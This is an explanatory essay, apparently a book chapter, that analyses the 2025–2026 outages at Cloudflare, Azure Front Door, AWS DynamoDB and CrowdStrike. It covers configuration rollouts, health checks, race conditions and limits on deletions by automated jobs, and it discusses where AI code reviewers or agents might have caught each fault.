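Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) is sympathetic to killswitches, because operators need ways to change a system when it behaves unexpectedly, but notes that Cloudflare's had never been used on an "execute" rule. Operators rarely use killswitches, so the code behind them remains untested in many of the situations where it might be needed. A company can reduce this problem by testing the killswitch on every kind of rule before an emergency.

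The older proxy's rules code was in Lua, which lets a program use an object without checking that it exists. Cloudflare's newer proxy is in Rust, whose compiler can require programmers to handle a missing object, and it processed the same setting without an error. But programmers can still tell a Rust program to crash when something is missing, and a program written that way was involved in Cloudflare's outage of November 18.

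Snapstone, the gradual release system that Cloudflare built afterwards, can also deliver settings like the one from December. Cloudflare has added a rule that its programs should keep the most recent saved configuration that worked if they cannot read a new one. That rule alone would probably not have helped on December 5, because the proxy could read the setting and failed only when it handled a request. CrowdStrike's sensor could also load the July file and crashed only when a named pipe gave it something to compare. In cases like these, either the program has to detect errors that begin after it has accepted new data, or an outside system has to detect them and reverse the change.

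### Reading both sides of an interface

In each outage, one part of a system allowed data that another part could not handle.

| Outage | Data that the checks or tools allowed | What the program could not handle |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Patterns in any of 21 fields | A pattern in field 21 |
| Google | Policies with blank fields | A blank field in the new quota checks |
| Cloudflare | A killswitch on any rule | A killswitch on an "execute" rule |

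CrowdStrike's mismatch would have been the easiest to find, by comparing the 21 fields in the definitions file with the 20 inputs in the sensor's code. CrowdStrike wrote a program to do this on the day of the outage, and it found no other template type with the wrong number of inputs. The check would have raised only one warning, a correct one, unlike the detectors for slow regular expressions.

The engineer who wrote the July instance, however, probably had no reason to count anything. CrowdStrike's engineers fill in instances on a screen that a program generates from the definitions file, so the screen would have shown 21 fields. The number of inputs was in the sensor's code, so for this engineer it counts as information held elsewhere. An AI agent that could use only the same screen would have known no more. With access to the sensor's code, it could have quickly compared the two numbers,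 if it had thought to check whether the screen was right.

At Google, the problem could have been noticed from either the policy or the code that read it. The policy had blank fields, which Google itself calls unintended, and the new Service Control code did nothing to handle missing values. Reading both would have shown that the blank fields were dangerous. The policy's author, whether a person or an automated job, may not have had access to the code, but the people who reviewed the code in May did, and they could have asked what would happen if a field were empty without knowing about the June policy.

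Cloudflare's mismatch was harder to see. The killswitch and "execute" rules both worked correctly, and finding the fault required following one rule's record from the point where the proxy skipped it to the code that later used it. The company's engineers could have done this using only the proxy's own code, but that code had worked for many years, and an engineer turning off an unused test tool during a security emergency will rarely stop to read it. An agent could read it quickly, if it knew that some customers were still on the older proxy. If it had read only the newer proxy's code, it would have concluded, correctly for that program, that the change was safe.

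Cloudflare now has AI reviewers compare its code with written rules. One rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state before processing anything. Cloudflare believes that enforcing such rules earlier would have kept the faulty code out of production. That is plausible for December's fault, because a reviewer can see the missing check without thinking of the killswitch. But engineers wrote the rules after the outages, when they knew which mistakes to describe.

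Each change also did something for the first time, a warning sign that operators could have noticed without reading any code. CrowdStrike's earlier channel files had only wildcards in field 21, and Cloudflare's records of past incidents might have shown that nobody had used the killswitch on an "execute" rule. Most first uses are harmless, so it makes more sense to test such a change on one machine than to block it, as long as the test includes activity that makes the program use the new data. CrowdStrike could have done this with a single Windows computer. Google would have needed a separate test system, because a policy that entered one region's database reached all the others within seconds.

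## Damage that appeared in another system or after the checks had passed

Testing a change on one machine reveals harm only if the harm appears on that machine before the test ends. In the bookshop, Checkout failed only in the evening, after the Search engineer had seen her change work all morning. In autumn 2025, two companies had global outages in which the changed system looked healthy. On November 18, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, which kept working while the proxy that relays customers' traffic failed. On October 29, new settings passed every health check at Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites, and crashed its servers about five minutes later.

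### A settings file built from a database query

Cloudflare's Bot Management scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program, and customers use the scores to block bots. A machine learning model calculates the score from traits called features, which are listed in a feature file. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a database query generated this file every five minutes and that Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network because attackers change tactics quickly. A database change could therefore alter the settings of every machine without anyone editing a setting.

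The database software, ClickHouse, spreads large tables over many servers. When users query a table in a database named `default`, ClickHouse sends subqueries to the underlying tables that hold the data, which are in a database named `r0`. These subqueries ran under one shared account. Cloudflare wanted them to run under the account of the user who started them, so that it could set limits for each user and keep one bad query from harming others.

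Users already had implicit access to the tables in `r0`, and at 11:05 UTC engineers made that access explicit. From then on, users could also see those tables in `system.columns`, where ClickHouse lists the columns of every table visible to the user. The program that generated the feature file used this list to find out which features existed. Prince gives its query in this form:

```sql
SELECT name, type
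FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
ORDER BY name;
```

The query specifies a table but no database. In an invented case with two features, `system.columns` contains four rows for that table:

| Database | Name | Type | Returned before the change | Returned after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `default` | `path_length` | number | Yes | Yes |
| `default` | `request_rate` | number | Yes | Yes |
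| `r0` | `path_length` | number | No | Yes |
| `r0` | `request_rate` | number | No | Yes |

After the change, the program receives `path_length` and `request_rate` twice each. The query returns only names and types, so the result doesn't show that the duplicates come from another database. Adding the condition `AND database = 'default'` to the query would have kept the result unchanged.

The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60, so doubling them to about 120 would still have fit. The bad file had more than 200, so `r0` must have contributed more than about 140 rows, over twice as many as `default`. Prince writes in one place that the file doubled and in another that the rows more than doubled, but does not explain the extra rows.

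When the newer version of the proxy read the oversized file, its limit check correctly returned an error. The next code to run used `unwrap`, a Rust method that takes a result if there is one and otherwise stops the program. Visitors to customers' websites got an error page.

### Failures in products unrelated to bots

Customers on the older proxy saw no error pages, but the proxy gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those that did not use it were unaffected. The older proxy was the one that failed on December 5.

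Other Cloudflare products depended on the same proxy. Requests to Workers KV, a data store, pass through it, so many failed. Most people could not log in through Access, though those already logged in were unaffected. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, did not load. The dashboard where customers manage their settings was mostly working, but its login page uses Turnstile, so most customers could not log in. Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed responses, because they used a lot of processor time adding information to every unhandled error.

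In the notation used for the bookshop, the database engineers expected E = {database}, but the actual set A also contained the proxy, Workers KV, Access, Turnstile and the dashboard. The database behaved as planned, so someone watching everything in E would have seen a successful change.

### Why diagnosis took until the afternoon

Prince dates the first failures to 11:20 in the text and to 11:28 in the timeline. An automatic test raised an alert at 11:31, but engineers did not restore most traffic until 14:30. Much of the delay occurred because the errors rose and fell.

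Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good file otherwise. Suppose a share *p* of the cluster has been updated and each query runs on a random part. A file is then bad with probability *p*, and the next file differs from the current one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share of the cluster updated | Chance that a file is bad | Chance that the next file differs |
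|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The network could thus fail, recover five minutes later and fail again. Halfway through the rollout, the next file would have had a 50% chance of restoring the network, even if an engineer had just tried a useless remedy. This would have made any remedy hard to judge. Staff tried redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts, but Prince does not mention whether a chance recovery misled them. The errors became constant only when every database server had the change.

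Cloudflare updated the database cluster gradually, which reduced how much of the time the network was broken but not the number of customers at risk. With a tenth of the cluster updated, about one file in ten was bad, but each bad file went to all of Cloudflare's machines. A health check on the database after each stage would have passed, because the database was returning accurate answers.

External measurements show the same swings. In ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), a test of one service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. ThousandEyes attributes this to some proxies having loaded a good file while others had crashed on a bad one. Prince's explanation, that good and bad files alternated across the whole network, is more convincing because Cloudflare's error counts showed the entire system recovering and failing. A mixture of working and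 crashed proxies would have produced a steadier level of errors.

Internal faults do not usually clear without help, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. Then, by coincidence, the company's status page also went down, although it is hosted elsewhere and does not depend on Cloudflare. Staff had recently seen a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, and some thought an attacker was now targeting both systems. This was a reasonable inference, because independent systems seldom fail together by chance and the engineers did not yet know of an internal fault.

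The team also began by trying to repair the wrong product, Workers KV, because the first sign of trouble appeared there. At 13:05 engineers switched Workers KV and Access to the older proxy, which reduced the harm but did not reveal the cause. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped the creation of new files at 14:24, manually queued an older file for distribution, and had it on the whole network by 14:30.

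The engineers spent more than two of the roughly three hours after 11:28 looking for the cause, and six minutes deploying the good file. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* argues on similar grounds that Cloudflare had the means to repair the network from the start and lacked only information. It criticises the company's initial list of repairs for adding controls, such as more switches for turning features off, but hardly any feedback to operators. It concedes that its questions benefit from hindsight, as any accident analysis does, but the criticism still seems right. Someone could have plotted the number of features in each file without knowing what would go wrong, and the graph would have jumped from 60 to more than 200 as the errors rose.

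Some customers directed their visitors away from Cloudflare without waiting for a fix. ThousandEyes saw the first do so at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X, which was affected along with OpenAI and Anthropic, moved to its own servers at around 13:40. X became reachable again, but network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Customers who left Cloudflare also gave up its bot protection.

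After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. Everything was back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare later made it a rule that programs should keep their old settings when they cannot read new ones. That would have helped, because the proxy failed while loading the file.

### Why Azure Front Door's health checks passed

Azure Front Door receives requests for many companies' websites, and for Microsoft's own services, at more than 200 locations around the world. Its control plane translates each customer's settings into metadata for the servers there. On October 29, 2025, the servers crashed worldwide, and customers had trouble for more than eight hours.

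Microsoft at first blamed "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (a tenant is a customer), The Stack reported the next day. In its final review, which Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft described the customer changes as valid. Two versions of the control plane had handled a particular sequence of these changes and together produced metadata that the servers could not process safely. Microsoft has not published the sequence. Something similar could happen in the bookshop if an old tool stored a 10 per cent discount as 10, a new tool stored it as 0.10, and an employee created a discount with one and edited it with the other. Both steps would be legitimate, but Checkout might not be able to handle the result.

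A protection system released customers' changes in stages and moved on only when the servers reported good health. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe what each server did with a new configuration:

1. A master process loaded it.
2. Worker processes, which handle visitors' requests, used it for new requests, while requests already in progress continued with the old one.
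3. The server reported success to the protection system.
4. When all the workers had the new configuration, the master process freed the memory that the old files occupied.

The crash came in the fourth step, after the report of success. Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to a bug in reference counting, in which a program counts the users of a piece of data and deletes the data when the count reaches zero. If three requests are using a file but the count is two, the program deletes the file when two of them finish, and the third may crash the next time it reads the file. Microsoft has not said whether the error was of this kind.

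The final review gives the times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | Customer changes produce the incompatible metadata |
| 15:36 | The metadata reaches a pre-production stage, which stays healthy |
| 15:39 | Most sites have it |
| 15:41 | Crashes begin in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | Crashes have spread to sites worldwide |
| 15:48 | Monitoring alerts the engineers |

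The protection system reacted within two minutes of the first crash, but by then there was little left to protect. It had waited only about a minute between stages, while the fault took about five minutes to appear. If *w* is the wait after a stage and *d* is the delay before the fault shows, the first stage can stop a rollout only if

*w* > *d*.

Suppose a company releases a change to 1, 5, 25, 50 and finally 100 per cent of its servers, and each server crashes five minutes after receiving it.

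| Wait after each stage | Servers with the change at the first crash | Time from first stage to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 25% | 8 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 1% | 24 minutes |

Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits, so that a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site instead of 5 to 10. It also made servers finish processing a configuration before they report success, which should reveal this kind of fault within 10 seconds. The second change seems better, because customers also use Azure Front Door to send out firewall rules, and 45 minutes is a long time during an attack. By March 2026 Microsoft had reduced the rollout time to about 20 minutes. No practical wait is long enough to catch every delayed fault, however. The defect in Microsoft's gateway servers was in place for more than three months before the Exchange outage of 2026.

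Microsoft has also given each server a separate process, the Food Taster, that loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. In a drill in January 2026, engineers deliberately fed it a faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds and customers noticed nothing (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Azure Front Door*). The drill does not show whether the Food Taster would catch another cleanup fault. It could do so only if it also frees old files before approving new ones and the fault can occur without real requests in progress.

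### A last known good configuration that was bad

After each successful rollout, the protection system saved a copy of the settings as the last known good configuration, for use in automatic rollbacks. On October 29 it counted the rollout as successful before the first crash, so the saved copy included the incompatible metadata, and restoring it would have brought the fault back.

Microsoft kept earlier copies but chose not to use them, citing the stability of the system. Restoring one would presumably also have undone valid changes that other customers had made since. Instead, engineers began removing the faulty entries from the latest copy by hand at 17:10. The corrected version was available to every site by 17:50, a little over two hours after the first crash, but recovery took another six hours.

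The servers were slow to return because the crash had taken down the master process, which the workers needed to run. A server can normally restart in about an hour from its local store of translated settings. Another defect discarded this store, so the servers had to translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft has since changed the servers to discard only the settings of a customer whose configuration fails, and to keep workers running when the master process crashes.

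A saved configuration is likely to be free of a delayed fault only if the system has run on it for longer than the fault takes to appear. Microsoft now keeps a separate set of servers for some of its own critical services on a day-old configuration. This protects those services from faults that appear within a day, but it would be unacceptable to a customer who has just blocked an attacker, because the old configuration would not include the block.

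In a different Microsoft outage, on September 30, 2026, saved configurations restored customers' connections. Some customers connect their private networks to Azure through redundant gateways. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, an operating system update restarted gateways, and the system marked them healthy before they had recovered their routing settings. The update then restarted their partners too, and some customers lost their connection. After failing for about 30 minutes to fetch their settings, the gateways loaded the last known good copies stored on them and reconnected. The copies worked because the settings had not caused the outage. Microsoft expects to finish a stricter health check for these gateways by March 2027.

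### What a search of stored queries could have found

The Cloudflare outage needed several facts to be true at once, and different teams probably held them.

| Fact | Where someone could have found it | Grade for the database engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The change would make `r0` visible in `system.columns` | The plan for their own change | Readable |
| The feature query did not specify a database | The code that generated the file | Held elsewhere |
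| The proxy stopped if a file had more than 200 features | The proxy's code | Held elsewhere |
| The query would return more than 200 rows | Nowhere, until someone ran it | Unrecorded |

Prince does not mention whether the database engineers could open the other teams' code, which would make the two middle facts readable as well.

The engineers knew that their change would add rows to ClickHouse's lists of tables and columns. If they had searched stored queries for any that read those lists without specifying a database, they would probably have found the missing filter. A code search can miss a query that a program assembles as it runs, but a log of executed queries would include it, if Cloudflare kept such a log. A query that runs every five minutes would appear there 288 times a day.

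An engineer who found the query, expected every row to appear twice and compared the resulting 120 features with the limit of 200 would still have approved the change. Running the query with the old and new permissions and counting the rows would have given the correct number, even if nobody had noticed the missing filter. The engineer would then have had to find out which program used the result and what it did with a longer list. An AI agent with access to the code and a test account could do all of this quickly, but only if it first considered that letting users see more could break something.

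The customers whose changes led to the Azure outage could not have foreseen it, since their settings were valid and they could not see how Microsoft processed them. Microsoft had not tested every feature across different versions of its control plane, so it had no record of the incompatibility. It did have a warning earlier that month, when a newer version of the control plane produced faulty metadata, according to a preliminary Microsoft review copied by Boltrics (2025), a company whose software depends on Azure. The protection system blocked that metadata, but engineers bypassed the system while cleaning up the metadata, and on October 9 servers crashed in Europe and Africa. Microsoft traced the two outages to different defects, so fixing the defects behind the first could not have prevented the crash on October 29. Broader testing of both versions might have prevented it, but Microsoft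 had only twenty days between the outages and expected to need until February 2026 to complete such tests.

The weakness in the health check was easier to find than the bug because it followed from Microsoft's own design. Servers reported success before they cleaned up, and the protection system moved on after about a minute, so a fault in the cleanup could pass every stage. If Microsoft had held each change in pre-production for ten minutes, the servers there would have crashed before the metadata reached a customer, but every customer's change would have taken ten minutes longer.

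## Automated jobs that deleted live configuration

In the next two outages, automated programs made the harmful changes. On October 19, 2025, an Amazon program that clears out old settings deleted the ones that directed customers to DynamoDB, the company's database service, in Northern Virginia. On February 20, 2026, a new Cloudflare program began deleting blocks of internet addresses that customers were still using. Both programs used data to select what to delete, then deleted it without human approval, as an unattended AI agent might.

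### How Amazon keeps DynamoDB's addresses current

DynamoDB's DNS records direct customers to hundreds of load balancers. Amazon constantly adds servers, shifts traffic and works around failures, so software updates these records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes its two components:

- The DNS Planner watches the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, which lists the load balancers that should receive traffic and each one's share.
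- The DNS Enactors apply plans by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in different Availability Zones (separate groups of data centres), so updates continue if one fails.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave more detail in a conference talk, automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. For each plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of records beside the old one. It then changes the top record, the one customers look up, to point to the new set. Amazon keeps recent sets so that operators can return to one by changing the top record again. Route 53 might eventually run out of room for old sets, so after an Enactor finishes applying a plan, it deletes the sets of much older plans.

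DynamoDB has several endpoints, which are names that customers can connect to. An Enactor locks each endpoint before changing it. Other Amazon teams that use this design keep their locks in DynamoDB. Howard's team might need the Enactors to repair DynamoDB itself, so it stores each lock as a text record in Route 53 instead. If a lock is already taken, the Enactor waits and tries again.

### The order of events that emptied the record

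Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the endpoints, usually quickly. On October 19 one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind. In the timeline below, A is the slow Enactor, B is a faster one, and the plan numbers are ones Howard made up for illustration.

1. A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, and starts on the endpoints.
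2. A repeatedly finds a lock taken and waits before each new attempt.
3. The Planner writes dozens of newer plans.
4. B picks up plan 145, which passes the check, and applies it to every endpoint.
5. B starts its clean-up, which looks for plans much older than 145.
6. A gets the lock for DynamoDB's regional endpoint and applies plan 110 there, replacing plan 145. It does not repeat the check from step 1.
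7. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The regional endpoint now has no addresses.

Step 7 happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. A did harm only because it acted between B's update and B's deletion. The table shows the other possible orders in a simplified version of the system, which Younas built for *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (2025). In that version, an Enactor skips a plan that no longer exists.

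| Order of events | Plan in use afterwards |
|---|---|
| A applies 110, B applies 145, B deletes 110 | 145 |
| B applies 145, B deletes 110, A skips 110 | 145 |
| B applies 145, A applies 110, B deletes 110 | None |

The lock did not prevent the third order. According to Howard, each update to Route 53 begins by confirming that the Enactor still holds the lock, and A did hold it. A checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was out of date by then.

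Howard also thinks the race would have stayed hidden if the Planner had written fewer plans. Most new plans came from routine changes, such as added capacity, that could have waited hours. With fewer plans between A's plan and B's, plan 110 would not have been old enough to delete.

### Why the next plan did not repair it

The Planner was still writing plans, and the next one should have filled the empty record, but a safety feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor changes the top record, it also updates a rollback record to point to the set previously in use. It makes both changes in one transaction, so either both succeed or neither does. Because the live set had been deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle this, so every new plan failed on every Enactor.

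Amazon's engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS as the source of the outage by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. One alarm had directly identified the cause, but the team needed 15 minutes to find it among hundreds of others. The plans also had long random identifiers that tired people found hard to tell apart. Many of the repair tools did not work because they relied on the Enactor. They presumably did so because Amazon had designed it to work in any outage. This was a circular dependency like the one that locked out Facebook's engineers, although the system's designers had taken care to avoid one when they chose where to keep the locks.

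Engineers restored the records by 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as resolvers discarded their cached empty answers. The engineers did not yet know exactly how the race condition worked, but it could have happened in any region, so they had switched off the automation worldwide by 5:38 a.m. DynamoDB could run for days on its existing plans because it did not urgently need new capacity. Amazon had deployed the fix to every region by October 28.

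Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five reliability mechanisms that contributed to the DynamoDB outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Their role in the outage isn't a good reason to remove them. With only one Enactor, for example, all updates would stop whenever it failed. The rollback record probably did the most to lengthen the outage. Howard believes that the event would still have been very large without the stuck Enactors, but that DynamoDB would have recovered quickly.

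### From DynamoDB to virtual machines and load balancers

AWS divides the outage into three periods, which overlap. Times are Pacific.

| Period | What customers experienced | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | They could not open new connections to DynamoDB | The empty DNS record |
| 2:25 a.m. to 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines failed to start, and some that started later had connection problems until 1:50 p.m. | Expired leases, then a backlog of network settings |
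| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Connections through some load balancers failed | Unreliable health checks |

The second period affected EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. A management system holds a lease on each physical server in EC2 and checks the server every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 p.m. and the leases slowly ran out. Virtual machines already running were unharmed, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, customers who asked for a new machine got errors about insufficient capacity, although EC2 had enough physical servers.

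The management system then tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, a metastable failure like the one at Exchange. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management servers, which emptied their queues, and by 5:28 every physical server had a lease again. This recovery caused a second backlog in the system that distributes the network settings new virtual machines need before they can communicate. That backlog lasted until 10:36.

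The late settings caused the third period. The system that runs health checks for Amazon's Network Load Balancers brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failing and passing, and automation kept removing capacity from DNS and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failovers, which returned the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. AWS counts the period as ending at 2:09 p.m., when engineers switched the failovers back on.

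Amazon is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. It is also building tests of lease recovery.

Redshift, a data analysis service, looked up user groups through an interface in Northern Virginia, so customers in every region who logged in with one kind of Amazon credential could not run queries. Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account data then gave it invalid responses. The site could bypass that system only if the system did not respond, so it blocked legitimate customers.

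### Checks that expire before the change

Enactor A's check was correct when A made it, but the state changed before A acted on it. This is usually called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the same weakness in AI agents, where the state an agent reads in one step changes before the agent acts on it in the next.

The gap is often longer for an AI agent than for an ordinary program, because a language model may take seconds or minutes to decide what to do. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a test with two agents on one cluster of servers. The first had to find and repair every service running a faulty program version. The second had to prepare a canary by copying the version that one of those services was using. The first agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the second read the version before the first had repaired it. Both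 agents completed their tasks and reported success, but the canary ended up with the faulty version. The result would have been correct if either agent had waited for the other to finish.

The remedy is to test the condition as part of the change. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared kinds of check on sixteen database operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, while a second program altered the data. When they forced the alteration to happen between the check and the change, a separate check beforehand was no better than no check. Either way, 45.5 per cent of the writes were unsafe, which was every write where the alteration mattered. When the database tested the same conditions as it made the change, none of these writes were unsafe.

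Without forced timing, the separate check let through at most 0.2 per cent. A team could run hundreds of ordinary trials and see nothing wrong, which helps explain how such a flaw can survive testing.

Deletions were harder to protect. In one case that Zheng and colleagues added, the database was supposed to delete a file only if nothing referred to it, but a new reference appeared in a different table just before the deletion. The check looked only at the file's own record, so it allowed the deletion every time. Also searching the other table caught references that were complete when the deletion began, but missed those still in progress. The deletion became safe only when the program deleting the file and the program adding the reference had to take the same lock, which raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

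Amazon's clean-up faced a similar problem, because the top record, not the plan itself, showed whether customers were using the plan. To delete plan 110 safely, B would have had to check the top record and keep A from changing it until the deletion was finished. Alternatively, A could have compared plan 110 with plan 145 in the same transaction that replaced plan 145. The change to A would have been enough to prevent this outage, but the change to B would also have protected a live plan that was old for some other reason.

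### Cloudflare's parameter with no value

Cloudflare's fault did not depend on timing. Some of its customers own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces for them through BGP. Cloudflare's staff removed prefixes from the service by hand when customers wanted this. The company considered such manual changes risky and was automating them as part of Code Orange, its reliability programme after the outages of late 2025.

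The replacement was a job that ran regularly. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that it requested a list of prefixes awaiting deletion from the Addressing API, which manages the company's record of customer addresses. It then deleted every prefix on the list, together with related records. They published both the request and the test that the server applied to it:

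```go
// The clean-up job
d.doRequest(ctx, http.MethodGet, `/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`, nil)

// The server
if v := req.URL.Query().Get("pending_delete"); v != "" {
```

`Get` returns the value of the parameter after the question mark, and the server selects the prefixes awaiting deletion only if that value is not empty. The job sent the parameter's name without a value, so the server returned every customer prefix.

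| Request ends in | Value the server sees | Prefixes returned |
|---|---|---|
| `prefixes` | Empty | All |
| `prefixes?pending_delete` | Empty | All |
| `prefixes?pending_delete=true` | `true` | Those awaiting deletion |
| `prefixes?pending_delete=false` | `false` | Those awaiting deletion |

The last row follows from the same test, which accepts any text. The job's author treated `pending_delete` as a flag that only had to be present, while the server's author expected it to have a value. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) first thought the job had left out the filter, a mistake he had seen several times, and then noticed that the job had sent one.

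Returning everything by default is convenient for a person browsing a list, but dangerous for a program that deletes whatever it receives. The server could have rejected an empty value with an error. Cloudflare could also have given the deletion list its own address, so that a misspelled request would fail instead of returning live prefixes. Cloudflare plans to standardise how the interface defines such parameters, which should make malformed requests easier to detect.

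### Fifty minutes of deletions

The release that contained the job finished at 17:46 UTC, and the job started at 17:56. Changes to the Addressing API's data took effect across Cloudflare's network immediately. Engineers began investigating at 18:13, when one of Cloudflare's own websites failed, and by 18:46 one of them had found and stopped the job. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of its customers' 4,306 prefixes, and traffic to those addresses could no longer reach its network.

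Cloudflare had tested the new feature, but mainly for customers removing their own prefixes. No test covered a job that changed customers' data without an instruction from them. The company also acknowledges that the mock data in its staging environment was inadequate, without saying what was missing. The data may have lacked prefixes that the job should leave alone. If every prefix in a test database awaits deletion, the correct request and the faulty one return the same list, so the test doesn't reveal the fault.

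Stopping the job prevented further deletions but restored nothing. How quickly customers recovered depended on how much the job had deleted:

| What the customer had lost | What restored the service |
|---|---|
| Only the BGP announcement | The customer could switch it back on in Cloudflare's dashboard |
| The announcement and some service bindings, the records that assign a prefix to Cloudflare's products | The customer could switch on some prefixes but not others |
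| The announcement and all service bindings | Cloudflare had to send the bindings to every machine in its network again |

Cloudflare told customers about the dashboard at 19:19, and roughly 800 prefixes were back by about 20:30. The other 300 or so needed the update to every machine, which ran from 21:08 to 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the outage's total length at 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their own timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes from the first withdrawal.

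Laravel (2026), which hosts web applications, detected the failure at 18:42, four minutes before the job stopped. At about 19:40 it tried to switch its prefixes back on and found the option locked. The applications it hosts kept running normally, but some of their users could not reach them until 21:57.

Part of the delay came from the design of the database, which stored customers' chosen settings in the same place as the settings in use on the network. When the job deleted the settings in use, it also deleted the customers' choices. Cloudflare plans to separate the two and to release saved copies of the settings gradually, which would let engineers restore a copy from before the fault. It was already working on this in February but had not finished.

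### What a cap on deletions would have saved

The job deleted about 1,100 prefixes in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute if it worked at an even pace. The even pace is an assumption. With a cap of 50 deletions per run, the job would have stopped after

50 ÷ 22 ≈ 2.3 minutes,

about 15 minutes before anyone at Cloudflare began to investigate. If the job worked faster or slower at first, the time would change but the loss would not. At most 50 prefixes would have gone, or 1.2 per cent of the total, as long as the job didn't simply start again.

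Other companies have used such limits for years, often after a similar accident. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, recall a Google engineer who tried to have the disks erased on one rack of machines. A faulty query instead selected every machine in Google's content delivery network, and the clean-up took two days. Google's automation now needs approval from a central service before such actions. The service might, for example, allow at most 1 per cent of a type of machine in a data centre to go out of use per hour.

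Counting the deletions before making any is even safer. octoDNS, a tool for managing DNS records, by default rejects a plan that would delete more than 30 per cent of the existing records, unless there are fewer than ten existing records. A Microsoft tool that copies user accounts between directories stops before deleting anything if it would delete more than 500 objects. Cloudflare's job had its full list of deletions at the start, so either rule would have stopped it immediately.

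| Rule | Effect on Cloudflare's job | Prefixes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | An engineer stops it after 50 minutes | About 1,100 |
| Stop once 30 per cent are gone | It would stop at 1,292, which it never reached | About 1,100 |
| Stop after 50 | It stops after about 2.3 minutes | 50 |
| Allow 1 per cent per hour | It pauses after 43 | 43 |
| Refuse a list that covers more than 30 per cent | It never starts | 0 |

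The second and last rows use the same percentage limit, but only the last would have helped. A generous limit can work well when applied to a complete list, even if it would be useless when applied to a running total.

A strict cap will sometimes block legitimate work, such as removing all 200 of a customer's prefixes. Google lets staff override its rules for cases like this, and the overrides expire automatically. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that stops changes when they are too fast or too broad, but has not published the thresholds.

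A cap of this kind would not have stopped Amazon's clean-up, which routinely deletes old plans and caused the harm on October 19 by deleting just one. A suitable limit would have to apply to what remained, like the minimum capacity that Amazon set for S3's subsystems in 2017. If the automation had blocked any deletion that left an endpoint without addresses, plan 110 would have stayed in use. That plan was out of date, but it still listed load balancers, and the next plan could have replaced it.

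### What the code showed, and what depended on timing

Both jobs chose what to delete by an indirect sign instead of checking whether anyone was using it. Amazon's clean-up went by age, and Cloudflare's by whether a prefix appeared in a reply. Such signs can be reliable for years and then fail when someone changes the conditions they depend on. Google describes an earlier case in which engineers had left the first disk of some machines unused to make a database faster. A year later, an automatic process treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the entire database, though Google had other copies.

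Cloudflare's mistake could be found by reading the code. The job was part of an Addressing API release, so the people who wrote and reviewed it could presumably open the server's code too. The job's request and the server code that handled it each look reasonable alone but contradict each other. A reviewer who saw only the request would have found the right parameter in it. An AI agent reviewing the job could have checked within seconds how the server handled that parameter.

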